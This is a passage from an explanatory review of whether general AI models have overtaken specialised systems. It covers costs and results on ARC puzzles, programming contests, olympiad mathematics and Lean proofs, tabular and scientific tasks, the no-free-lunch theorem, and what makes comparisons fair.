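HRM was not cheap to run despite its low weight count, because the network had to train before it could answer. Its run on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles cost $148.50, or $4.64 for each of the 32 it solved. The table gives the cost per solved puzzle for other systems. TRM's figure assumes a price of $2 an hour for each of its four GPUs, which ran for about three days. Frieder's uses the contest limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, given in ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

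| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle tried | Cost per puzzle solved | Training in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | ARC-AGI-1, hidden | 32% | $1.48 | $4.64 | all |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44.6% | about $1.44 | about $3.20 | all |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% | $0.002 | $0.004 | all |
| HRM | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | 2% | $1.68 | about $84 | all |
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 | not the pretraining |
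| Frieder's system | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | 87.2% | up to $0.42 | up to $0.48 | not the pretraining |

A small network is by far the cheapest way to score 44% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde trained one for an hour and a half on a single consumer GPU. GPT-5.2, a general model from December 2025, cost about $12 a puzzle, so even if it had solved every puzzle, each solution would have cost about 3,000 times as much as Vakde's. On ARC-AGI-2, the general model in Frieder's system costs less per solved puzzle than NVARC and far less than HRM.

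The comparison leaves out the cost of creating the general model. If that cost was $100 million, charging it all to 120 puzzles adds more than $800,000 per puzzle, while spreading it over a billion queries of every kind adds ten cents per query. The second figure is fairer, as it is for other foundation models, but if a system queries the model many times per puzzle, the comparison should include every query.

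Using a general model need not be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a complete run in September 2026 cost $26,098 for a score of 62.7% on the standard software, and $18,817 for 99.9% with preserved reasoning. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the contest's own games in nine hours on one GPU, which would cost $45 even at $5 an hour. The scores are not strictly comparable because the games differ, but the costs differ by a factor of several hundred.

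Cost per solved puzzle is also misleadingly low for systems that solve only easy puzzles. The most extreme case is AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules using hand-written pattern detectors. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each, or $0.00026 per solved puzzle. Spending as much on AlexNot as one of Frieder's solutions costs would not let it solve the other 87%. But it is cheap enough to run before or alongside another system, and Case and Danger's combination of it with NVARC scored 31.53% on Kaggle.

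## Programming contests and mathematics: specialised systems that were overtaken

A puzzle solver can test a candidate rule on the example grids before it answers. Programming contests and formal mathematics allow stricter tests, because a computer can run a program on hidden inputs or check every step of a proof. In 2024, AI developers got their best contest results in both fields from systems with hand-designed search or selection, but general models had overtaken those systems by July 2025.

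### Choosing which programs to submit

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs to solve six problems, each divided into subtasks. Contestants can make up to 50 submissions per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two language models that reason at length before answering, o1-ioi and o3. OpenAI made o1-ioi by training the general model o1 further on programming and adding a procedure for this contest. o3 was a later general model without that procedure.

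For o1-ioi, the procedure went as follows:

1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs and others that checked whether an input obeyed the problem's rules. OpenAI kept 256 inputs per subtask that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
3. Software ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped candidates whose outputs all matched.
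4. A learned function scored each candidate, with penalties for failing the public examples or the generated tests. A group's score was its members' average, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it.
5. The system submitted the best candidate from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. Once it had solved a subtask, it discarded candidates for broader subtasks that disagreed with the solution.

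OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating earlier contests. The table gives scores out of 600 on the 2024 problems, where a gold medal required about 360.

| Model | How submissions were chosen | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | designed procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | the 50 attempts with the most reasoning | 50 | 396 |

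The procedure added 57 points but left out programs o1-ioi had written that were worth another 149, enough to raise the model's score to gold-medal level. With o3, OpenAI needed only a crude selection rule, because the model had learned to test its own work. It often wrote a slow program that was easy to get right, then checked the outputs of its faster submission against the slow program's.

Ratings on the contest website Codeforces show in more detail how much each step contributed. The general o1 had a rating of 1673, and extra training on programming raised this to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The simple filter therefore accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained from selection. An early version of o3 reached 2724.

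The two systems were not compared at equal compute. OpenAI had trained o3 for longer, and it does not report how much compute either system used. It sampled far fewer programs from o3, about 1,000 per problem, but each may have involved more reasoning. The results show that training can replace a designed procedure, but not that doing so takes less compute.

Designed procedures also remain useful to people who cannot train a stronger model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) again grouped programs by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn. With this method, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes another specialised pipeline, which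 combines training on contest problems with repeated correction of the model's answers.

### Geometry from a fixed set of rules

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems, worth seven points each. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to work on them. Google DeepMind used two systems to attempt the 2024 problems, one of which handled only plane geometry.

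That system, AlphaGeometry 2, works in a formal language of short statements, such as "cong a b c d", which means that segments AB and CD have the same length. A deduction engine applies fixed rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. Many proofs also need a point that the problem does not mention. To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add the midpoint M of BC. Triangles ABM and ACM then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. A language model proposes such points, and the engine runs again with each one. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they have proved.

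Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, trained AlphaGeometry 2's language model on about 300 million synthetic theorems. To make them, a program drew random diagrams, the deduction engine derived every fact it could from each diagram, and the program traced each fact back to the points and steps needed to prove it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2024, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 40.9. The deduction engine alone solved 16, and the general models o1 and Gemini's reasoning version solved none.

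The gap between 16 and 42 overstates the language model's contribution. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) tested a deduction engine on 30 IMO problems, with randomly chosen points added to the diagrams. The engine solved 25, as many as the first AlphaGeometry had solved with a trained language model, and hand-written rules for choosing points raised this to 28. Much of the performance evidently came from the engine and from making many attempts.

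The formal language also limited which problems the system could solve. The first AlphaGeometry's language could express 66% of the IMO's geometry problems, and its designers had to extend it by hand to reach 88%. The extended language still could not express six of the 50 problems, which involved inequalities or a variable number of points, so no amount of compute could solve them. This limit is the raised floor E in the scaling formula, which only more human work could lower.

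### Searching for proofs in Lean

AlphaProof, the other system, handled the rest of the IMO. It works in Lean, a programming language in which proofs are code and a small program called the kernel checks every step. People have written Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems for Lean.

A user builds a proof with commands called tactics. To prove that some prime is larger than n, the user can use one tactic to define p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The user then has to prove that p is prime and larger than n.

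Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how AlphaProof chooses tactics. A transformer with three billion weights suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero explores the most promising ones. Any one of the suggested tactics may be enough to prove a goal, but when a tactic splits the goal into parts, every part needs a proof.

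AlphaProof's transformer first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. For the main training, a Gemini model translated about a million problems into 80 million formal statements. Even mistranslated statements were useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. For a hard problem, AlphaProof can also generate many variants and train on them before returning to the original.

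The table gives the share of problems solved on past IMO problems without geometry and on problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

| Compute per problem | Method | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

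Going from the top row to the bottom takes 360,000 times as much compute but doesn't quite double the share of IMO problems solved. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. People first translated the problems into formal language. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved three others, including one that only five contestants solved, but each took two to three days. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. PC Gamer's *Google’s AI solved four out of six problems* (2024) reports that the mathematician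 Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the answers, noted that human contestants would have scored higher with that much time. He also expected the times to fall.

### General models from the 2025 olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

General models overtook these specialised systems within a year. In July 2025, an advanced version of the general model Gemini scored 35 points at the IMO, enough for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model that, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, had no tools and no training specific to the IMO. Google's model was less purely general, because Google had given it past solutions and hints.

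The rise from 28 to 35 points exaggerates the progress. Epoch AI's *We Didn’t Learn Much from the IMO* notes that the 2025 exam had five relatively easy problems and one very hard one, which neither model solved. But an easier exam does not explain how general models managed without human translators and days of computation. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a language model from the Chinese company RedNote got all 42 points in July 2026.

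General models were next used on unsolved research problems. By August 2026, OpenAI had used one to solve ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) puts the cost at under $2,000 each at token prices, but notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many failed attempts it had paid for. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September and had written the results out in Lean.

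On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person more than four and a half years to read at 10,000 lines a day.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes. Explaining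 the proof to people takes longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted on 22 November, still relied on the Lean code for some essential steps.

### How long the specialised systems led

In programming, o1-ioi competed in September 2024 and OpenAI published o3's higher score in February 2025, so o1-ioi's lead lasted five months at most. In mathematics, Google DeepMind made its announcements 361 days apart, on 25 July 2024 and 21 July 2025.

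The lead in geometry alone is harder to date. The first AlphaGeometry appeared in January 2024, and Chervonyi and colleagues still reported a score of zero for general models in February 2025. Five months later, Gemini solved the geometry problem at the IMO. The lead therefore lasted about 18 months, though one problem is a much weaker test than the 50 that AlphaGeometry 2 attempted.

These are intervals between public results, not measurements of when general models overtook specialised ones at equal compute. The general models very likely used far more training compute. AlphaProof is also only partly a specialised system by Sutton's standards, since it combines search with learning from its own attempts. General models made the separate prover and its search over tactics unnecessary at the IMO, but they still learned by trial and error, as o3 did.

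### What general models replaced and what they kept

In both fields, the discarded parts guided the search for an answer, such as o1-ioi's grouping and ranking of candidates, AlphaProof's tree search and AlphaGeometry's fixed deduction rules. The parts that check answers survived. A model like o3 still runs its code on test inputs, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked in Lean.

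Lean is highly specialised. People designed its logic, and its library, Mathlib, contains years of expert work. But Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof, however strange, so it does not limit a better model the way AlphaGeometry's rules did. It also becomes more useful as models write proofs too long for people to read. Myers (2026), who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 IMO problems, drew on the bitter lesson to argue that an AI should be able to prove geometry theorems in Lean without a custom engine.

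*Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division within one project. The team built Fuse, software for translating mathematics into Lean, with the bitter lesson in mind, and kept the instructions for AI agents separate from everything else. In early 2026, agents followed a prescribed sequence of writing, reviewing and proving, and people checked the results. By September, the team had removed most of that structure because newer models could plan long tasks themselves, but it kept the records of each project, the Lean tools and the verification.

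Asher and colleagues used Fuse for much of a proof about the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. For the last two weeks, one researcher directed general coding agents outside Fuse. These agents produced two to five times as much Lean code per day as Fuse's agents did on another task. The team measured few of their design changes separately, so their account is a record of what they found useful rather than a controlled test.

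Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In the Kakeya project, one statement assumed that a set of tubes filled out an exact slab, which is impossible. An agent "proved" the statement, since anything follows from an impossible assumption. A newer model found that mistake, but people had found several others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because experts had settled the statement beforehand.

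### The cost of a proof in 2026

AlphaProof is no longer competitive on cost. At an assumed $1 per TPU-hour, its 50 TPU-days per problem cost $1,200. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model, scored 30 points on the 2026 IMO for 12 cents. That score was the best of several runs, and AI models graded the proofs, which were in ordinary language, so the result is not equivalent to proofs checked in Lean. But the cost difference is so large that this comparison could be far off and AlphaProof would still be more expensive.

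Newer specialised provers compete more strongly with general models. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the older general models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 proved none of the hard algebra problems in FATE-H, while specialised provers proved some. A simple agent running a newer general model then reached 66%. Leanstral 1.5, which Mistral AI trained for Lean, reached 87%, according to i-SCOOP's *Mistral Leanstral 1.5 formal verification within reach for every developer*. On tasks from a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, Leanstral scored 43.2 against 39.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, at a seventh of the cost.

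Opus is expensive, but cheaper general models may do the same work. Asher and colleagues gave seven general models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians use to build a proof. The costs for four of the models include failed attempts.

| Model | Lemmas solved, of 52 | Hard lemmas solved, of 13 | Cost per solved lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 52 | 13 | $0.080 |
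| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 12 | $0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 12 | $0.526 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | 10 | $0.041 |

The most expensive model cost about 13 times as much per lemma as the cheapest, a wider gap than the one between Leanstral and Opus 4.6. The study included no specialised prover, and its lemmas were too easy to rank the models by ability. Still, the cost gap suggests that beating Opus on cost is not enough to show that a specialised prover beats general models as a class.

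Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* reports that Leanstral solved 587 of the 672 Putnam problems in PutnamBench, which are written in Lean, with eight attempts of up to four million tokens each. Several systems had solved all 672 by September 2026, including one that ran on the general model DeepSeek V4. Mistral AI puts the cost of another top system, Aleph Prover, at $54 to $68 per problem.

Specialised control of general models still saves money. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses failed attempts to decide whether to continue or start again with a different plan. The agent cut costs by 28.2% on part of PutnamBench without losing performance. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports savings of up to 30.9% compared with the strongest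 alternative.

Choosing a cheaper model can save more. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes agents that proved every theorem in a program-correctness benchmark, at a median of about a dollar and three minutes per theorem. Trying a cheaper model first cut the total cost by two thirds. Leanstral may still be the cheapest choice for some Lean work, but the evidence for specialised control is better than the evidence for specialised provers. None of the studies cited here tested specialised provers against the cheapest current general models on the same problems.

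### Whether other fields will follow

In programming and mathematics, unlike in many fields, a computer can easily check answers and developers can produce training problems in bulk, as AlphaProof's 80 million statements show, so a general model can use extra compute to practise with reliable feedback. Results from these two fields are therefore weaker evidence about fields where each correct answer requires a laboratory experiment, as with protein structures, or must wait for the outcome, as in forecasting.

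Exact checking may not be essential, though. The general models of 2025 wrote their IMO proofs in ordinary language, which no program could check with Lean's certainty. Hubert and colleagues had described verifying such reasoning as an open problem. Approximate grading was evidently good enough for contest mathematics, but it is less reliable in research. Asher and colleagues cite a study of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which 68.5% of 200 candidate solutions from a Gemini system were fundamentally flawed.

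Plentiful problems and answers that are easy to check are not enough to make a general model win. Chess has both, and Stockfish, a specialised engine, still leads. But chess engines play against the clock, whereas a mathematical proof is equally valid whether it took an hour or a month to find.

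## When a specialised system is the better choice

The time limit that favours Stockfish is one of several conditions that might favour a specialised system. Comparing all seven contests helps find the others.

| Contest | Built-in knowledge | Scarcest resource | Who leads in late 2026 | How the lead has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces between atoms | Rotational symmetry, locality | Time per answer | Specialised networks on molecules and on speed; a tie on crystals | Networks that learn rotation from data have caught up on crystals |
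| Chess | Search and network inputs fitted to chess | Time per answer | Stockfish, a specialised engine | Leela won two championship seasons in 2019 and 2020, Stockfish all 12 since |
| Tables of data | Splits on one column at a time | Data, or time per answer in live checks | Pretrained models on most tables up to 100,000 rows; boosted trees under tight time limits | Trees led in 2022 and began losing ground by 2025 |
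| Time series | Trends and seasonal patterns | Data | Models pretrained on time series, but only narrowly on long monthly series | Pretrained models overtook statistical ones on broad benchmarks |
| Protein structure | Alignments, pair table, triangle updates | Data | Hybrids such as ESMFold2, roughly level with AlphaFold 3 | Alignments became optional, while triangle multiplication stayed |
| Grid puzzles | Alterations that preserve a puzzle's rule | Data | General language models; small networks are cheapest on ARC-AGI-1 | Small networks led for about a month at most in 2025 |
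| Programming contests and mathematics | Rules for selecting programs, deduction rules, search over proof steps | Time per answer | General models, with Lean checking the proofs | Specialised systems led in 2024 and lost the lead by July 2025 |

Specialised systems outperform general ones outright only in chess and in predicting the forces in molecules. Elsewhere, they are still used where answers have to be fast or cheap, or as parts of a larger system. A shortage of training compute is seldom a reason to choose one, because someone else has usually trained the general model already.

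### Five conditions

Building a problem's structure into a system should help when that structure is known exactly, because a true assumption doesn't rule out any correct answers. The best evidence comes from predicting the forces between atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that networks with built-in symmetry improved faster with compute than plain networks did, which casts doubt on the common view that a change of architecture only multiplies a network's error by a constant. Averaging the plain network's predictions over rotated copies of each molecule lowered its error by a constant factor but did not close the gap, and extra copies soon stopped helping.

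The same contest also casts doubt on the condition, since PET learned rotation from data and tied on crystals. Chemists know exactly the graph that a molecule's bonds form, yet Rezaee describes how MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as text, beat networks designed for graphs on several tasks. Smaller models of this kind lost track of rings and branches until their developers supplied the graph. The number of examples a network would need to learn a structure therefore seems to matter more than whether the structure is exactly true. A true assumption can also be incomplete. For example, AlphaGeometry 2's deduction rules were valid, but its language could not express every problem.

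Scarce data are a good reason to specialise only when related data are also scarce, or too different to help. Scarcity favoured AlphaFold 2, which had geometry built into its design. But general models can also do well with little task data if they have learned something useful from other data. Pretrained models first overtook boosted trees on small tables, and general language models lead on ARC-AGI-2.

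The evidence for choosing a specialised system is stronger when latency is tightly limited, as it was in the fraud check with its 2-millisecond limit. In the tests in *Beyond IID*, CatBoost gave the best accuracy for its speed. Two pretrained models improved on a tuned CatBoost by 2.5% but took much longer to make predictions.

General models can sometimes be faster, however. A tuned RealMLP, which needs separate training for each table, took even longer than the two pretrained models. Neuralk-AI reports that the ten best entries on TabArena take from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, so the choice of model can affect speed more than the choice between general and specialised. Energy use is harder to judge because the comparisons in the seven contests measure time, operations or money instead. Stockfish can run on a phone, which suggests that it uses little energy but doesn't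 show how much it uses per game.

Very large numbers of similar queries favour specialisation, even when nobody is waiting for the answers, because they spread the cost of designing the system. However, the specialised system saves money only if it can reuse its work from one query to the next. In long simulations of moving atoms, the small DPA4C networks can be worth using despite their larger errors. Forecasting is a weaker case for specialisation, because AutoARIMA starts afresh on every series and is much slower than the pretrained TimesFM-3.

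Chess also supports the last condition, a stable task. Its rules do not change, so Stockfish's developers have been able to improve the same engine for many years. Olympiad geometry hardly changes either, yet specialised systems led there for only about 18 months. A stable task gives developers longer to benefit from their work, but general models can catch up in that time. When the task does change, a narrow design can fail completely, as the Tiny Recursive Model's best Sudoku version did on mazes.

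Chess meets every condition except scarce data. A live fraud check has a tight time limit and handles very many queries, but fraudsters change their methods. The conditions are a useful checklist, but they came from the seven contests, so those contests cannot test them independently.

### Transformers tuned for one task

Competing systems usually differ in many ways, but two experiments from 2026 kept most of a transformer fixed and tuned one kind of component to a particular task.

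A transformer passes each number through a curve between the layers that multiply and add. Without these curves, much of the network would reduce to a single multiplication. Most transformers use a standard curve such as GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced this curve with a spline, a chain of short straight lines whose heights training can adjust. They also replaced a similar component in the attention layers, but that helped much less.

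They made each variant in two stages:

1. They trained several networks on one task, each with its own weights but all with the same spline. They adjusted the weights on most of the training data and the spline on the rest, to keep it from fitting one particular network.
2. They froze the spline and trained a new network from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

Teney and colleagues tried eight toy tasks, including adding four-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance and copying a sequence. They trained the networks for 500 to 5,000 steps of 512 examples each. The tuned networks learned faster, and on addition and nested arithmetic they needed a third to a half as many steps. They also varied less from run to run. But few of these benefits carried over to other tasks. A spline tuned for addition helped with addition in reversed digits, while many other combinations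 did worse than a standard transformer.

The gains on ordinary language were much smaller. On web text, a 12-layer network with 162 million weights reached a loss of 3.68 with the tuned spline, compared with 3.72 for the standard curves. The exact spline also raised training time from about 8 hours to 23. Teney and colleagues eliminated nearly all of the added time by approximating the spline with a polynomial, which gave a loss of 3.69. A test of such approximations on a network with 20 million weights used about 80 million tokens, or four per weight. Splines tuned on one language or code dataset generally worked about as well on the others.

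*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* describes a larger study in which an overlapping team trained more than 6,000 models with 40 to 120 million weights. The seven datasets covered web text, Wikipedia, children's stories, Shakespeare, Java, Python and school mathematics. This time each variant had two splines with 64 heights each, so only 128 numbers passed from the tuning stage to the new network. The team compared networks at fixed token budgets, with 4,096 tokens per step. In mathematics, they checked that the advantage lasted up to about 20 tokens per weight.

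On each of seven datasets, variants tuned for that dataset beat the standard transformer. On 12 types of mathematics question, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.0% with four layers and from 88.4% to 89.7% with 12. Networks trained on a single type of question gained more, between 3.5 and 7.5 points. Splines tuned on language roughly matched standard curves on mathematics, but splines tuned on mathematics did worse than standard curves on language and code. Most of the splines tuned on mathematics also didn't transfer to other types of mathematics question.

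The team also tuned splines on text with shuffled tokens, and these splines worked poorly. The useful splines had therefore captured more than token frequencies.

Both studies suggest that specialisation helps most on a narrow task and does the most harm when the task changes. They are weaker evidence that it saves compute. In the larger study, the tuning stage trained 20 networks in parallel, and the team repeated it with four learning rates. The token budgets in the comparison exclude this tuning. A frozen spline can be reused, so the extra compute might be worthwhile for a dataset on which many networks will train. Nobody has shown that the gains hold in large models, and on children's stories the advantage shrank as training went on.

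### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Both studies relate their results to the no-free-lunch theorem, which people often cite as proof that every problem needs its own method. In its best-known form, the theorem states that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the theorems with three bowls of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, the oatmeal is either tasty or not, and someone predicts which, based on the previous mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible sequences of outcomes. A prediction rule needs one prediction for the first morning, two for the second and four for the third, because it must cover every possible history. These seven predictions allow 2⁷ = 128 possible rules.

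Every one of the 128 rules, sensible or silly, is right each time in exactly one of the eight histories and wrong each time in another. It makes one mistake in three of the histories and two mistakes in the other three. If all eight are equally likely, its average error is

(0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2

The result that no learning method beats guessing on average depends on treating all possible histories as equally likely. If they were, two tasty breakfasts would tell you nothing about the third, and nobody could learn anything from experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept this assumption. They defend the weaker claim that for any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method therefore needs an inductive bias.

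David Wolpert, who proved the original No Free Lunch theorems, does not claim that all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. He warns that pointing out that real problems are not equally likely doesn't settle which method to use, because someone still has to give a reason to think that a particular method suits those problems.

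*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real data from very different fields tend to be simple, in the sense that a short computer program could generate them, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns too. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into pictures. Convolutional networks could still learn from these pictures, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The researchers also found that trying many models on held-out data and keeping the best one carries little risk of overfitting, so a general system could choose the model, which engineers now do by hand.

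Wolpert correctly objects to earlier arguments of this kind that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about which problems occur, but that one assumption may hold in a great many fields. The theorem implies that a general model must do badly on some problems, but not that anyone needs those problems solved or that a specialised system would do better in any particular field. One general model could therefore win all seven contests without contradicting it. The theorem also compares only the accuracy of predictions, not the compute needed to make them.

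### Eight meanings of "replacing"

Whether a general model has replaced a specialised one also depends on what "replaced" means. Rezaee distinguishes eight senses of the word in an August 2026 review of 186 papers. The verdicts below are about language models that receive structured data, such as tables, graphs or molecules, as text.

| Sense | What the language model has to do | Rezaee's verdict |
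|---|---|---|
| Functional | Predict as accurately | Sometimes, with very few examples |
| Statistical | Learn from as few examples | Not established |
| Computational | Reach the same accuracy with similar compute or time | No |
| Robustness | Cope as well with altered or unfamiliar data | No |
| Structural | Make the same use of the structure, such as a symmetry | No |
| Practical | Match the cost, latency and reliability of its confidence | No |
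| Universal | Handle many kinds of task without redesign | Partly |
| Orchestration | Direct specialised models effectively | Yes, increasingly |

The structural sense is the hardest to test, because a model can get the right answers without using the structure. In one direct test that Rezaee cites, researchers gave a language model the same graph in different wordings. Its accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A model that relied on the graph itself should have given much the same answers each time.

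Rezaee also argues that specialisation often moves to another part of the system instead of disappearing. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each started with text or sequences, found them insufficient and added structural information back. Besides SaProt with its structure tokens, Rezaee cites CARTE, which connects a table's entries in a graph, and chemists who gave language models tools that work on molecular graphs. The teams shared no authors or institutions, which makes it less likely that they copied one another.

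TabPFN also fits this account, since its developers built their assumptions about tables into its synthetic training data. But the claim becomes empty if any useful design that remains counts as relocated specialisation. Programming contests offer a better test. There, o3 needed only a crude rule in place of o1-ioi's selection procedure, so most of the specialised part disappeared. Rezaee does not call relocation a universal law, and this example supports that caution.

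The verdicts rest on narrower evidence than the table suggests. The review does not cover chess or olympiad mathematics, and it has only two references on protein structure and one on code. The "no" for computation relies on the three forecasters that Tan and colleagues tested. Shuffling a series barely changed the gap between the versions of these forecasters with and without a language model, but Rezaee writes that it barely changed their predictions.

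Rezaee worked alone and did not register the method in advance, but measured some of the consequences. An automated search recovered 145 of the 169 papers it should have found. A second rater judged 240 papers without knowing which ones the selection rule had included, and agreed with the rule on 76.7%. Chance alone would have produced agreement on half. Rezaee estimates that the rule wrongly discarded about 6% of the eligible papers. About 40% of the works in the review are preprints with no confirmed peer-reviewed publication.

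### What a fair comparison needs

Rezaee rated 43 of the studies on six possible sources of bias. Of these, 86% gave too little information to judge whether the competing systems had equal budgets, and 88% did not address whether test data had leaked into training. In 40%, only a system's own developers evaluated it. Only three studies did well on at least four criteria and badly on none, and all three re-examined existing methods. One person made all these ratings, and an unclear rating means that a study left something out, not that its result is wrong.

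Equal tuning is hard to arrange. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried 12 combinations of settings for each of three networks, but took the settings for eSEN from earlier papers because it took a lot of compute to run. eSEN still won, but the lack of new tuning doesn't make that result stronger, because earlier researchers had already spent their own time and compute tuning it. A fair budget would count that work, just as it should count the 20 networks behind each tuned spline.

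A fair comparison also requires that the systems have the same information. Rezaee cites SimKGC, a language-based system that fills in missing facts in a database of linked entities. It beat several structural methods, but it could read descriptions of the entities, which those methods never received. The ability to use descriptions is a real advantage and may be a good reason to buy a language-based system, but a win that relies on extra information is weak evidence that the architecture is better. To judge the system and its architecture separately, researchers can test with and without the extra information, as Liu and colleagues did with hints about future events.

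Test data can leak into training. Tabula-8B, a language model for tables, appeared to beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points. Researchers later found test data in its training set. They also took the same underlying language model, trained it to follow instructions but not to handle tables, and got 92% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy.

Developers can also adapt a design to a well-known benchmark without training on its data. *Beyond IID* compared 49 datasets from TabArena with 20 new ones of the same general kind. Three pretrained models led on the old datasets, but RealMLP beat them on the new ones. The conventional models' ratings hardly changed. The new datasets may suit pretrained models less well, but the result is a good reason to test on data that developers have not seen.

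It also matters who chooses the tests. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 datasets with up to a million rows. On BeyondArena's large tables, the same model did far worse than the best conventional model. Part of the difference may be that BeyondArena also includes tuned neural networks. A buyer with a large table would do best to try both kinds of model on it.

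The last requirement is to count the total cost:

total cost = engineering + training + number of queries × cost per query

The published comparisons in the seven contests count chips, seconds or tokens, but not wages, which may be the largest expense for a small team. Suppose a specialised system costs $200,000 more than a general one to design and train, and saves a tenth of a cent per query at the same accuracy. It breaks even after 200 million queries, which takes 200 days for a bank that checks a million payments a day and about 55 years for a laboratory that makes 10,000 predictions a day. If new kinds of fraud force the bank to rebuild its system from scratch every three months, the bank never recovers the extra cost.

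## How cheaper compute moves the boundary

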